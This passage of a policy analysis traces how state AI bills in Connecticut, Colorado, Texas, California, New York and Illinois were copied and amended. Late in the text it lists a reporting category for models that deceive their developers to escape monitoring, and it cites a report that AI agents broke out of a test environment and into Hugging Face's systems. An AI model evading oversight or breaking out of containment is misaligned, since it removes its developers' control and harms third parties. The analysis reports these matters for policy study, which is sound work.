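AI tools may also make text similarity a less reliable measure of copying. In 2023 Massachusetts senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill to regulate generative AI whose title disclosed that he had drafted it with ChatGPT's help. Other sponsors do not have to disclose this, so the number of such bills is hard to establish. A legislator without staff can now have a model reword a template in minutes, which would lower its similarity score while keeping every duty and exemption. Two sponsors who ask the same model for a chatbot bill might also receive similar text without having seen each other's work.

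The same tools could give a small legislature some of the capacity it lacks. One staff member could ask an AI model to list every difference between a proposed bill and its source, including any duties the bill leaves out, and then check the list against the two texts.

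## Tracing the high-risk AI bills from Connecticut to Colorado and beyond

Reading the versions of a bill in order can show when a clause changed and sometimes who asked for the change, which a similarity score cannot. It also shows whether duties were added or deleted. The high-risk AI bills suit this method because many of their drafts, sponsors' statements and lobbying letters are public.

The bills in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas drew attention because they passed or came close. Most similar bills died early, so these few histories can't show how often legislatures strengthen or weaken the clauses they borrow. And if a committee makes an edit after a trade group asks for it, the request may not be the cause, because the sponsor or the governor may have wanted the same thing.

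### Connecticut's first text

Senator James Maroney wrote SB 2 with help from the multistate group of lawmakers he led, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). CBIA, a state business association, noted in *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* that the bill included rules for private companies even though a separate working group inside Connecticut had not agreed on any.

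SB 2 required developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The bills in this family use that term for unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

The bill's reach depended on its definition of a high-risk system. CBIA quoted an early version covering any system that makes a consequential decision or is "a controlling factor" in making it. A later committee version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), kept that phrase but covered only systems "specifically developed and marketed", or intentionally and substantially modified, for such decisions. Workday's template contains both limits, so the committee appears to have moved the bill closer to the template. The drafts don't show who requested the change.

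The state Senate passed SB 2 by 24 votes to 12 on April 24, according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House never voted, because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, threatened a veto.

### What Colorado changed before passing its act

Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, confirmed to The Colorado Sun (2024) that Connecticut's bill had influenced his own. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* said the Colorado bill had "borrowed heavily" from Connecticut's. The drafts support both accounts. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) repeated Connecticut's definition of a high-risk system almost word for word and started its duty of care on July 1, 2025, the date in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2024).

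Colorado's definition differed from Connecticut's mainly in using "substantial factor" instead of "controlling factor". It is unclear which state made this change first. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, credit Connecticut's SB 2 with introducing "substantial factor". But CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) still gave the test as "controlling factor" in mid-April. Connecticut senators may have changed the wording shortly before their vote.

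Colorado's legislators then widened the new phrase in stages:

- The introduced bill defined a substantial factor as AI output that is "a key factor" in a person's decision.
- A committee amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), changed this to any factor that "assists in making" the decision and is capable of altering its outcome.
- The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), kept that test and added any AI prediction or recommendation about a person that someone uses "as a basis" for the decision.

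The signed act also dropped the phrase "specifically developed and marketed", so Colorado had removed both limits that Connecticut's bill shared with Workday's template. An employer using ranking software probably could not have escaped the act by arguing that a recruiter controlled the decision, because the ranking helped the recruiter decide and could change who got an interview.

Other amendments weakened the bill. The introduced version defined algorithmic discrimination as AI use that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, while the signed act required that the use "results in" such treatment. Developers became responsible only for risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". A deployer's impact assessment had to describe steps to "mitigate" risks instead of "eliminate" them. Legislators also removed documentation duties for general-purpose models and district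 attorneys' role in enforcement. But they gave people a right to appeal adverse decisions.

The remaining provisions still made up the broadest state AI law of its time. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each high-risk system at least once a year and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. A company that met the act's requirements was legally presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they used a system as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on the developer's assessment.

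This duty of care was the milder of two approaches already proposed. California's AB 2930 would have prohibited a deployer from using a tool if an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. Rice and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum reported that industry representatives supported a duty of care in principle. Consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards.

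#### Several sources in one act

Colorado's act drew on more than one source. Its definition of AI closely follows one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

The act also exempted companies that use AI to test themselves for bias or to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This language closely matches a template from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group. Rice and colleagues identify that template as a common source of such exemptions. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, however, traced the act's framework to "an HR tech company".

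Workday told The Colorado Sun that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado. If that is correct, its ideas probably reached Colorado through Maroney's bill.

### Why the governor signed and the start date moved

Colorado's Senate passed the bill 28–7 and its House 41–22, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The final vote came on the last day of the session, one day after Connecticut's bill died. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's bill in May 2024 but sent legislators a letter objecting that it created "a complex compliance regime" with narrow exceptions for small deployers. He also feared that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and competition, and he urged legislators to improve the act before it took effect.

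Polis had said earlier that month that he was comfortable with the bill because its start date left the legislature time to revise it. The legislature had already moved that date from July 2025 to February 1, 2026.

Companies and consumer advocates wanted opposite revisions. The Colorado Technology Association called the process "rushed" and said the definition of AI could cover all software. It also objected that people would appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not tell whether an algorithm had discriminated. Scherer considered the enforcement provisions very weak and the small-business and trade-secret exemptions too broad. In December 2024, the software trade group BSA (2024) submitted edits to the act that would define a high-risk system by whether its purpose is to make a consequential decision.

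Legislators could agree only to postpone the act, this time to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's analysis, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay gave negotiators more time but produced no evidence about how the act worked, because no company had yet had to comply with it.

### Copies of an untested act

In February 2025, almost a year before Colorado's act was due to take effect, ten states had similar bills, according to *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

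Sponsors had warning that the central phrase, "substantial factor", was in dispute. Rice and colleagues had reported in September 2024 that neither side supported it. Industry groups found it unclear, while civil rights groups thought it gave too little protection.

New York City's law on hiring software, which covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment, was the nearest thing to a test. A 2024 study that Rice and colleagues cite checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The figures don't prove that the rest broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool. But they suggest a weakness in any law that lets companies judge how much their software influenced a decision, since outsiders can't easily tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules.

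#### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. The bill kept Colorado's basic structure, with duties of care for developers and deployers, but covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them. That wording restored a purpose-based limit that Colorado had removed. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill in March, arguing that it would especially burden small firms and start-ups and that existing laws already protected consumers.

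In Texas, Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione began with a broad draft in the autumn of 2024. Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024) reported that the draft targeted algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same list of decisions as Connecticut's bill. NetChoice called the draft a "good start" but said some provisions would stifle AI development. Capriglione filed a version as HB 1709, with a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems.

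The sponsor of Texas's HB 1709 replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. The final act dropped most of the clauses that linked the earlier bill to Colorado's law. It has no general duty of care and does not require private companies to assess their systems. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. If a hiring tool rejected older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, HB 1709 would have required the employer to look for the problem, while under HB 149 the attorney general would need evidence that someone meant to discriminate.

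#### Connecticut borrows its own bill back

Maroney returned in 2025 with a new SB 2 and promised to "stay as close as possible to the Colorado bill". His new text took Colorado's list of exempt technologies, dropped criminal justice from the covered decisions and limited the duty of care to a system's intended and contracted uses. Connecticut, which had supplied the original bill, was now adopting Colorado's amendments to it.

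The new SB 2 was also narrower than Colorado's act. A substantial factor had to alter the outcome of a decision, whereas in Colorado it needed only to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Companies had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers, and people could appeal only decisions based on inaccurate data. But MultiState also found additions, including duties for general-purpose AI developers and for "integrators", which build another company's AI into a product. Virginia's original bill had included separate duties for integrators before legislators removed them.

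The duty of reasonable care was still in the bill in April 2025, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). Senators had reduced SB 2 mainly to transparency rules by the time they passed it on May 14. Lamont had continued to warn that regulation might drive start-ups elsewhere. The House again adjourned without voting on it, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Connecticut Proposes Groundbreaking AI Regulation* (2024).

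### The lawsuit and Colorado's replacement

On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's act before it took effect. The company made four constitutional claims:

- The act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It regulated businesses outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce.
- Its key terms were too vague.
- It denied equal protection of the law.

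The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its press release, the department argued that the act violated equal protection both because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and because it exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". That exemption closely matches the Lawyers' Committee's template and was written to protect efforts against discrimination.

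Rodriguez introduced his replacement bill a week later, on May 1. The legislature passed it on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new bill dropped both features that the Justice Department had attacked, before any court had ruled. But legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, and its approaching June start date gave them another reason to finish. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose office would have enforced the act, was also sceptical of it, Jenner & Block wrote.

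The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The 2024 act required only that the output could alter the outcome.

Deployers must tell people beforehand that they use such technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain its role in that decision. People can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. Developers must give deployers information about a system's training data, limits and proper use, but only if they marketed, configured or licensed the system for consequential decisions. This condition resembles the "developed and marketed" limit that Colorado removed in 2024.

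Two weeks after Polis signed, Lamont signed a Connecticut law that covers several subjects, including chatbots. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment. *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, quotes the Connecticut law's definition of the covered technology, which is nearly identical to Colorado's. California's privacy regulations use similar wording, so both states may have drawn on those instead of on each other. The two states that started this family of bills still had wording in common, but it now dealt with notice and disclosure.

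The table follows five elements through the Colorado texts and into Connecticut's new employment rules.

| Element | Colorado, introduced 2024 | Colorado, signed 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | Connecticut, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI developed and marketed, or modified, for consequential decisions | AI that makes such decisions or is a substantial factor in them | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences such decisions | Similar technology, in employment only |
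| AI's role in the decision | "Key factor" | Assists and could alter the outcome | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | "Substantial factor" used to make or materially influence the decision |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Yes, but narrower for developers | No | No |
| Impact assessments | Yearly | Yearly, with an exemption for some small deployers | No | No |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys; a 60-day chance to fix violations in the first year | Attorney general only; a defence for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognised framework | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix violations, until 2030 | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination complaint |

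Colorado's legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming enforcement would take 0.4 of a full-time position. The new law exempts most healthcare providers and insurers from its main duties, except in employment, if they meet certain conditions. It no longer covers legal services.

The lawsuit continued after the repeal and could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry had won a narrower law, but in October business groups asked Weiser to reconsider his draft rules, saying they conflicted with existing laws and left little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

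### A repaired draft or a removed protection

Supporters of the replacement can argue that Colorado passed an unfinished draft in the last hours of a session and corrected it before anyone had to comply. The senator who wrote the 2024 act also sponsored the 2026 law, and the governor had asked for changes from the beginning. The 2026 bill passed with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

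Parts of the new text fit that account. It specifies that ranking and scoring can count as influence, which the 2024 act did not state outright. It also specifies that human reviewers must have training, access to the relevant evidence and authority to overrule the system, and must not simply accept its output. Under the old act, an employer might have satisfied the appeal right by having a manager glance at the software's score. The new law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own AI-related discrimination to someone else. Holland & Knight (2026) said this change called for immediate review of contracts with AI vendors.

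The other reading is that industry used the delays to remove the duties it disliked. The legislature deleted the duty of care, the risk programmes, the yearly assessments and the duty to report discovered discrimination. The remaining protections depend largely on the affected person to use them. Suppose a screening tool rejects 500 applicants, a disproportionate number of them older. Each can receive an explanation and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", but no single applicant can see the pattern. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to look for that pattern every year, and the attorney general could have demanded the results.

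Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law lets courts divide fault between developers and deployers. But an applicant who sues must first find evidence that might have been recorded in an assessment.

The first reading explains the clearer definitions better than the missing assessments. A legislature can clarify a vague definition without dropping a yearly check, so the deletions look like a decision to accept less prevention in return for lower compliance costs. Industry groups and the governor had both pressed to narrow the act, and the federal government had challenged it in court. The drafts don't show whose pressure was decisive. Colorado also had no record of what the assessments would cost or how much discrimination they would find, because it repealed them before any company had to complete one.

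## Tracing the frontier safety bills from California to New York and Illinois

Colorado's legislature removed most of the duties in its act after passing it, but the largest cuts to the frontier bills came before other states copied the text. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025, most of which New York and Illinois then copied.

### California's veto and second attempt

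Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The technology think tank ITIF objected in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that developers would have to predict what a model could do before training it and certify the prediction to a new state office, at the risk of a perjury charge. ITIF pointed out that even a leading academic paper in favour of regulating frontier models called such predictions very difficult.

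Legislators dropped the perjury penalty and the new office that August. The bill they passed still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international affairs think tank, critics feared that a fixed computing threshold would become outdated. They worried that it might eventually cover routine development but miss smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training.

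Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then enlisted a group of academics, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) in June 2025. The report strongly emphasized transparency and incident reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Within weeks, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to reflect that emphasis.

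SB 53 shrank further before it passed. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists changes that legislators made to answer opponents' concerns:

- They deleted a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They raised the revenue that makes a company a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They excluded models below the computing threshold.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The state's technology department now only recommends changes to the legislature.

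Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and deciding whether to deploy a model. But the act doesn't set the thresholds or specify what a developer must do when a model crosses one, so a company can reduce its obligations under the framework by promising less in it.

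Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law kept the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the bill he had vetoed.

### How New York's governor rewrote a bill that had already passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also banned deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the legislative tracking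 service BillTrack50. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than a year earlier, contained nearly the same ban.

Governor Kathy Hochul could not edit the bill, because a New York governor can only sign or veto ordinary legislation as passed. But the legislature usually finishes its session in June and sends bills to the governor over the rest of the year, which leaves months for bargaining under the threat of a veto. The bargain works like this:

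- The governor's lawyers send the sponsors a marked-up version of the bill.
- The governor and legislative leaders agree on changes.
- The governor signs the original bill and records the agreement in an approval memo.
- In the next session, the legislature passes the changes as a chapter amendment, so called because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

No court would force legislators to keep their side of the agreement, but a governor who felt cheated could veto their later bills.

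Hochul first demanded that SB 53's language replace the whole RAISE Act, according to two people who had seen her edits, cited in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. She signed the original bill in December 2025. Her memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the entire article that the RAISE Act had created and replaced it with a new one. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

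New York's new article is clearly based on California's text. California's findings begin with a statement that the state leads the world in AI innovation, followed by a list of AI's benefits that includes "wildfire forecasting and prevention". New York's findings repeat both passages, including the reference to wildfires, with the state's name changed. California's legislature also declared that whistleblower protections are a key means of increasing transparency. New York's version omits both that sentence and the protections.

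#### What the rewrite removed and what survived

The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced the test based on training costs with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that had spent $2 billion on training but had no revenue would have been a large developer under the original bill, but it need not publish a framework under the amended one. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, the amendment also removed the original bill's coverage of certain distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs.

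The *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that the original bill would also have let state officials see a developer's unredacted safety protocols on request. The final law requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't give officials a general right to see it. The state can, however, write rules requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

The biggest loss was the release ban. Suppose tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen and that its safeguards often fail. The original bill would have made it illegal to release the model if the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued. Under the final law, the developer must publish a summary of the test results and follow its own framework. If the framework would prevent the release, the developer can revise it and publish the new version with a justification within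 30 days. The attorney general can act if the developer breaks its framework or misleads the public, but not simply because the release was dangerous.

Opponents of such bans argue that "unreasonable" gives developers too little guidance, because a court would decide what it meant only after a release. That criticism of the wording is fair, but a legislature could have answered it by defining the risk more precisely, as the final law does for "catastrophic risk", instead of removing the ban. Other law still applies, and people harmed by a model may be able to sue for negligence.

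New York kept the original bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also emphasises a dedicated enforcement office that can write rules and is funded by developers' fees. California's definition was stricter in one respect, since it counts harm to more than 50 people, while the original RAISE Act counted harm to 100 or more.

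### What Illinois took from each state and what it added

Illinois initially modeled its legislation on California's SB 53. In February 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which even adapted SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster, renaming "CalCompute" to "ILCompute". The bill that passed, SB 315, has the same title but drops the cluster and adds several clauses from New York.

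The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, combines wording from the California and New York laws. It uses California's phrase in requiring the framework to describe how a developer "approaches" the ten subjects, whereas New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. Illinois's whistleblower section also follows California's, but the act's 72-hour deadline, penalties and registration rules follow New York's. The Illinois and New York registration rules both refer to a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines, which makes independent drafting unlikely.

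The 72-hour deadline was already in SB 1047, where it began when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The same phrase is in New York's and Illinois's laws but not in SB 53. The phrase therefore probably passed from SB 1047, which California never enacted, to New York and then to Illinois.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, "despite strong opposition by the Trump administration" to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026).

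#### The audit

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit of every large frontier developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York law. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough, but the amended New York statute contains no such requirement.

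From January 1, 2028, the process will work as follows:

- The developer hires an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
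- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit makes it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's transparency section, which includes following its framework, and doesn't judge whether the framework is strict enough. A developer that promised very little could get a clean report and still release a dangerous model.

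The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not license auditors or set its own standards for them. State officials are entitled only to a redacted report. Legislators can fix these weaknesses more easily than they could create an audit requirement from scratch, because the law already requires developers to open their records to an outsider.

### The provisions compared

Each mark in the table compares New York's amended law or Illinois's law with California's SB 53, unless the entry names another source.

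| Provision | California, 2025 | New York, as amended in 2026 | Illinois, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same tests, with an exemption for university research (copied, slightly weakened) | Same tests (copied) |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same (copied) | Same (copied) |
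| Published safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them (strengthened) | California's wording, but only from 2028 (copied, weakened by the delay) |
| Limits on releasing a model | None | No ban on dangerous releases (weakened from the original RAISE Act); large developers must register (new) | Large developers must register (copied from New York) |
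| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours (strengthened) | 72 hours; 24 hours (strengthened, copied from New York) |
| Independent audits | None | None (copied) | Yearly from 2028 (new) |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle safety risks; large developers need an anonymous reporting channel | None (weakened) | California's rules plus a state hotline (strengthened) |
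| Liability | Attorney general enforces the act; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Attorney general only; no private right to sue under the act (weakened) | No private right to sue under the act (copied from New York) |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million (strengthened, but weakened from the original RAISE Act) | Same as New York (strengthened, copied from New York) |
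| Federal safe harbour | Following an approved federal rule can satisfy the incident-reporting duty | Same, but the state must receive copies of the reports (strengthened) | Can satisfy the whole act, but only if federal rules require equivalent audits (weakened in scope, strengthened in its conditions) |

A federal safe harbour lets a developer satisfy a state law by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois's version is the broadest, but it has no practical effect yet because Congress has not required frontier developers to undergo audits.

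The only conditions New York and Illinois place on operating a model are their registration rules, which do not require developers to show that their models are safe. A large developer must identify itself, its main owners and a contact person, and pay its share of the state's costs. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

### Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah

Several other states considered frontier bills without passing them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts Michigan's HB 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill as signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes bills in both states as similar to SB 53.

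But Michigan's bill cannot have started as a copy of California's enacted law. The Carnegie Endowment compared it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act in July 2025, two months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The three bills probably drew on the same debate over SB 1047.

Neither Michigan nor Massachusetts had enacted a frontier law by late October 2026, when John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, listed only California, New York and Illinois as states that had. Both legislatures' terms end around the new year, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

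In Utah, the Republican sponsor of an AI safety bill withdrew it after the White House criticised it. Illinois's law survived the administration's opposition, perhaps because a Republican White House has less influence over a Democratic legislature. One withdrawn bill is weak evidence for that explanation, and Utah's short session also gave the sponsor little time to negotiate.

The three states that passed frontier laws all have well-staffed legislatures, Democratic majorities and Democratic governors, so comparing them can't separate the effects of staffing and party control. Massachusetts also has a nearly full-time legislature and unified Democratic control, but it has not passed a frontier bill. New York's well-staffed legislature copied California's findings almost sentence by sentence because the governor insisted on the California model.

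### New York prepares to enforce its law and considers a stronger one

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. On November 10, 2026, the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) opened an online portal where large developers must register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

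The public won't see the incident reports that developers file. New York exempts them from its public records law, as California and Illinois do from theirs. DIGIT must instead publish combined, anonymous information every year from 2028. That protects trade secrets and security details, but will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular company is underreporting.

The shared definition of a "critical safety incident" may also leave little to report. It has four parts:

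- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

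StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article mentions no deaths or injuries. If such an episode caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if the agents had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion into another company's systems might therefore fall outside all three laws' reporting duties.

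#### The RAISE Act 2.0

New York's sponsors began trying to strengthen the law soon after Hochul signed the amendment. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). This would address the main weakness of the California text, which lets developers decide how much safety to promise. The bill has not left committee.

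At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed a much broader bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop describes these main provisions:

- It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing models over three years, including companies without a public product.
- They would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated, and within 72 hours if a model's risk or research capabilities rise significantly.
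- Independent examiners with a state licence would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.
- DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities and restrict a model's deployment in New York.

The bill would restore a version of the spending test that Hochul removed, with a threshold ten times as high. The attorney general's power would partly replace the dropped release ban. The original ban left developers to decide whether a release was lawful. Under the new bill, the state would have to persuade a judge to block a release. That gives developers more certainty, but it works only if the state learns of the danger in time. The quarterly reports and outside examiners are meant to provide that information.

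Ben Snyder of Encode AI, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told StateScoop that regulators depend too much on what companies choose to disclose. Snyder said outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. A licensed examiner with a legal right to information would fix that problem if the state could hire or license enough qualified people. The bill's limits on computing power are its most ambitious part and the most likely to draw a legal challenge.

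New York's legislative term ends with the year, so the sponsors must reintroduce the bill in January. They will then have to deal with Hochul again, unless they have enough votes to override a veto.

### The state template goes to Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would add a federal definition of frontier models. OpenAI published its own proposal at about the same time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states.

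The effect of a federal law would depend on which state's text Congress copied. A law based on California's SB 53 would spare developers the Illinois audit and New York's 72-hour deadline, while one based on Illinois's SB 315 would require every large developer in the country to hire an auditor. Legislators therefore can't infer much from OpenAI's support for codifying the state laws until the company names the clauses it would keep.

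Preemption would matter more than any single clause. The draft's narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, would stop New York from enacting most of the RAISE Act 2.0. Under the "floor preemption" that Trahan now favours, New York could still pass stricter rules than Congress.

### A common floor or the weakest text

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, acknowledge meaningful differences between the New York and California laws but consider their "overwhelming convergence" more important. Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This support is notable because the think tank usually favours lighter regulation. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's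 choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. States with the same definitions could use California's guidance directly.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three states' laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, while Levi and colleagues at Skadden, another law firm, describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible. The definitions are nearly identical, but a developer could have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours to report the same incident in Illinois. It would probably prepare everything for the shorter deadline.

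Safety advocates worry that the least demanding version of a bill will prevail. Hochul's rewrite supports that worry, because it replaced a bill that restricted releases with one that mainly requires disclosure. But Illinois later chose New York's shorter deadline and higher penalties over California's, and it revived the audit requirement that California had deleted. Duties to publish, report and submit to checks have grown stronger as the text has spread. However, no state has restored a ban on releasing a dangerous model, and all three laws still let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

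OpenAI and Anthropic's support for SB 315 fits either view. They may have judged its protections sensible, or they may have found it easy to accept a duty to follow their own frameworks. According to SB 53's findings, major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

#### The effect on smaller companies

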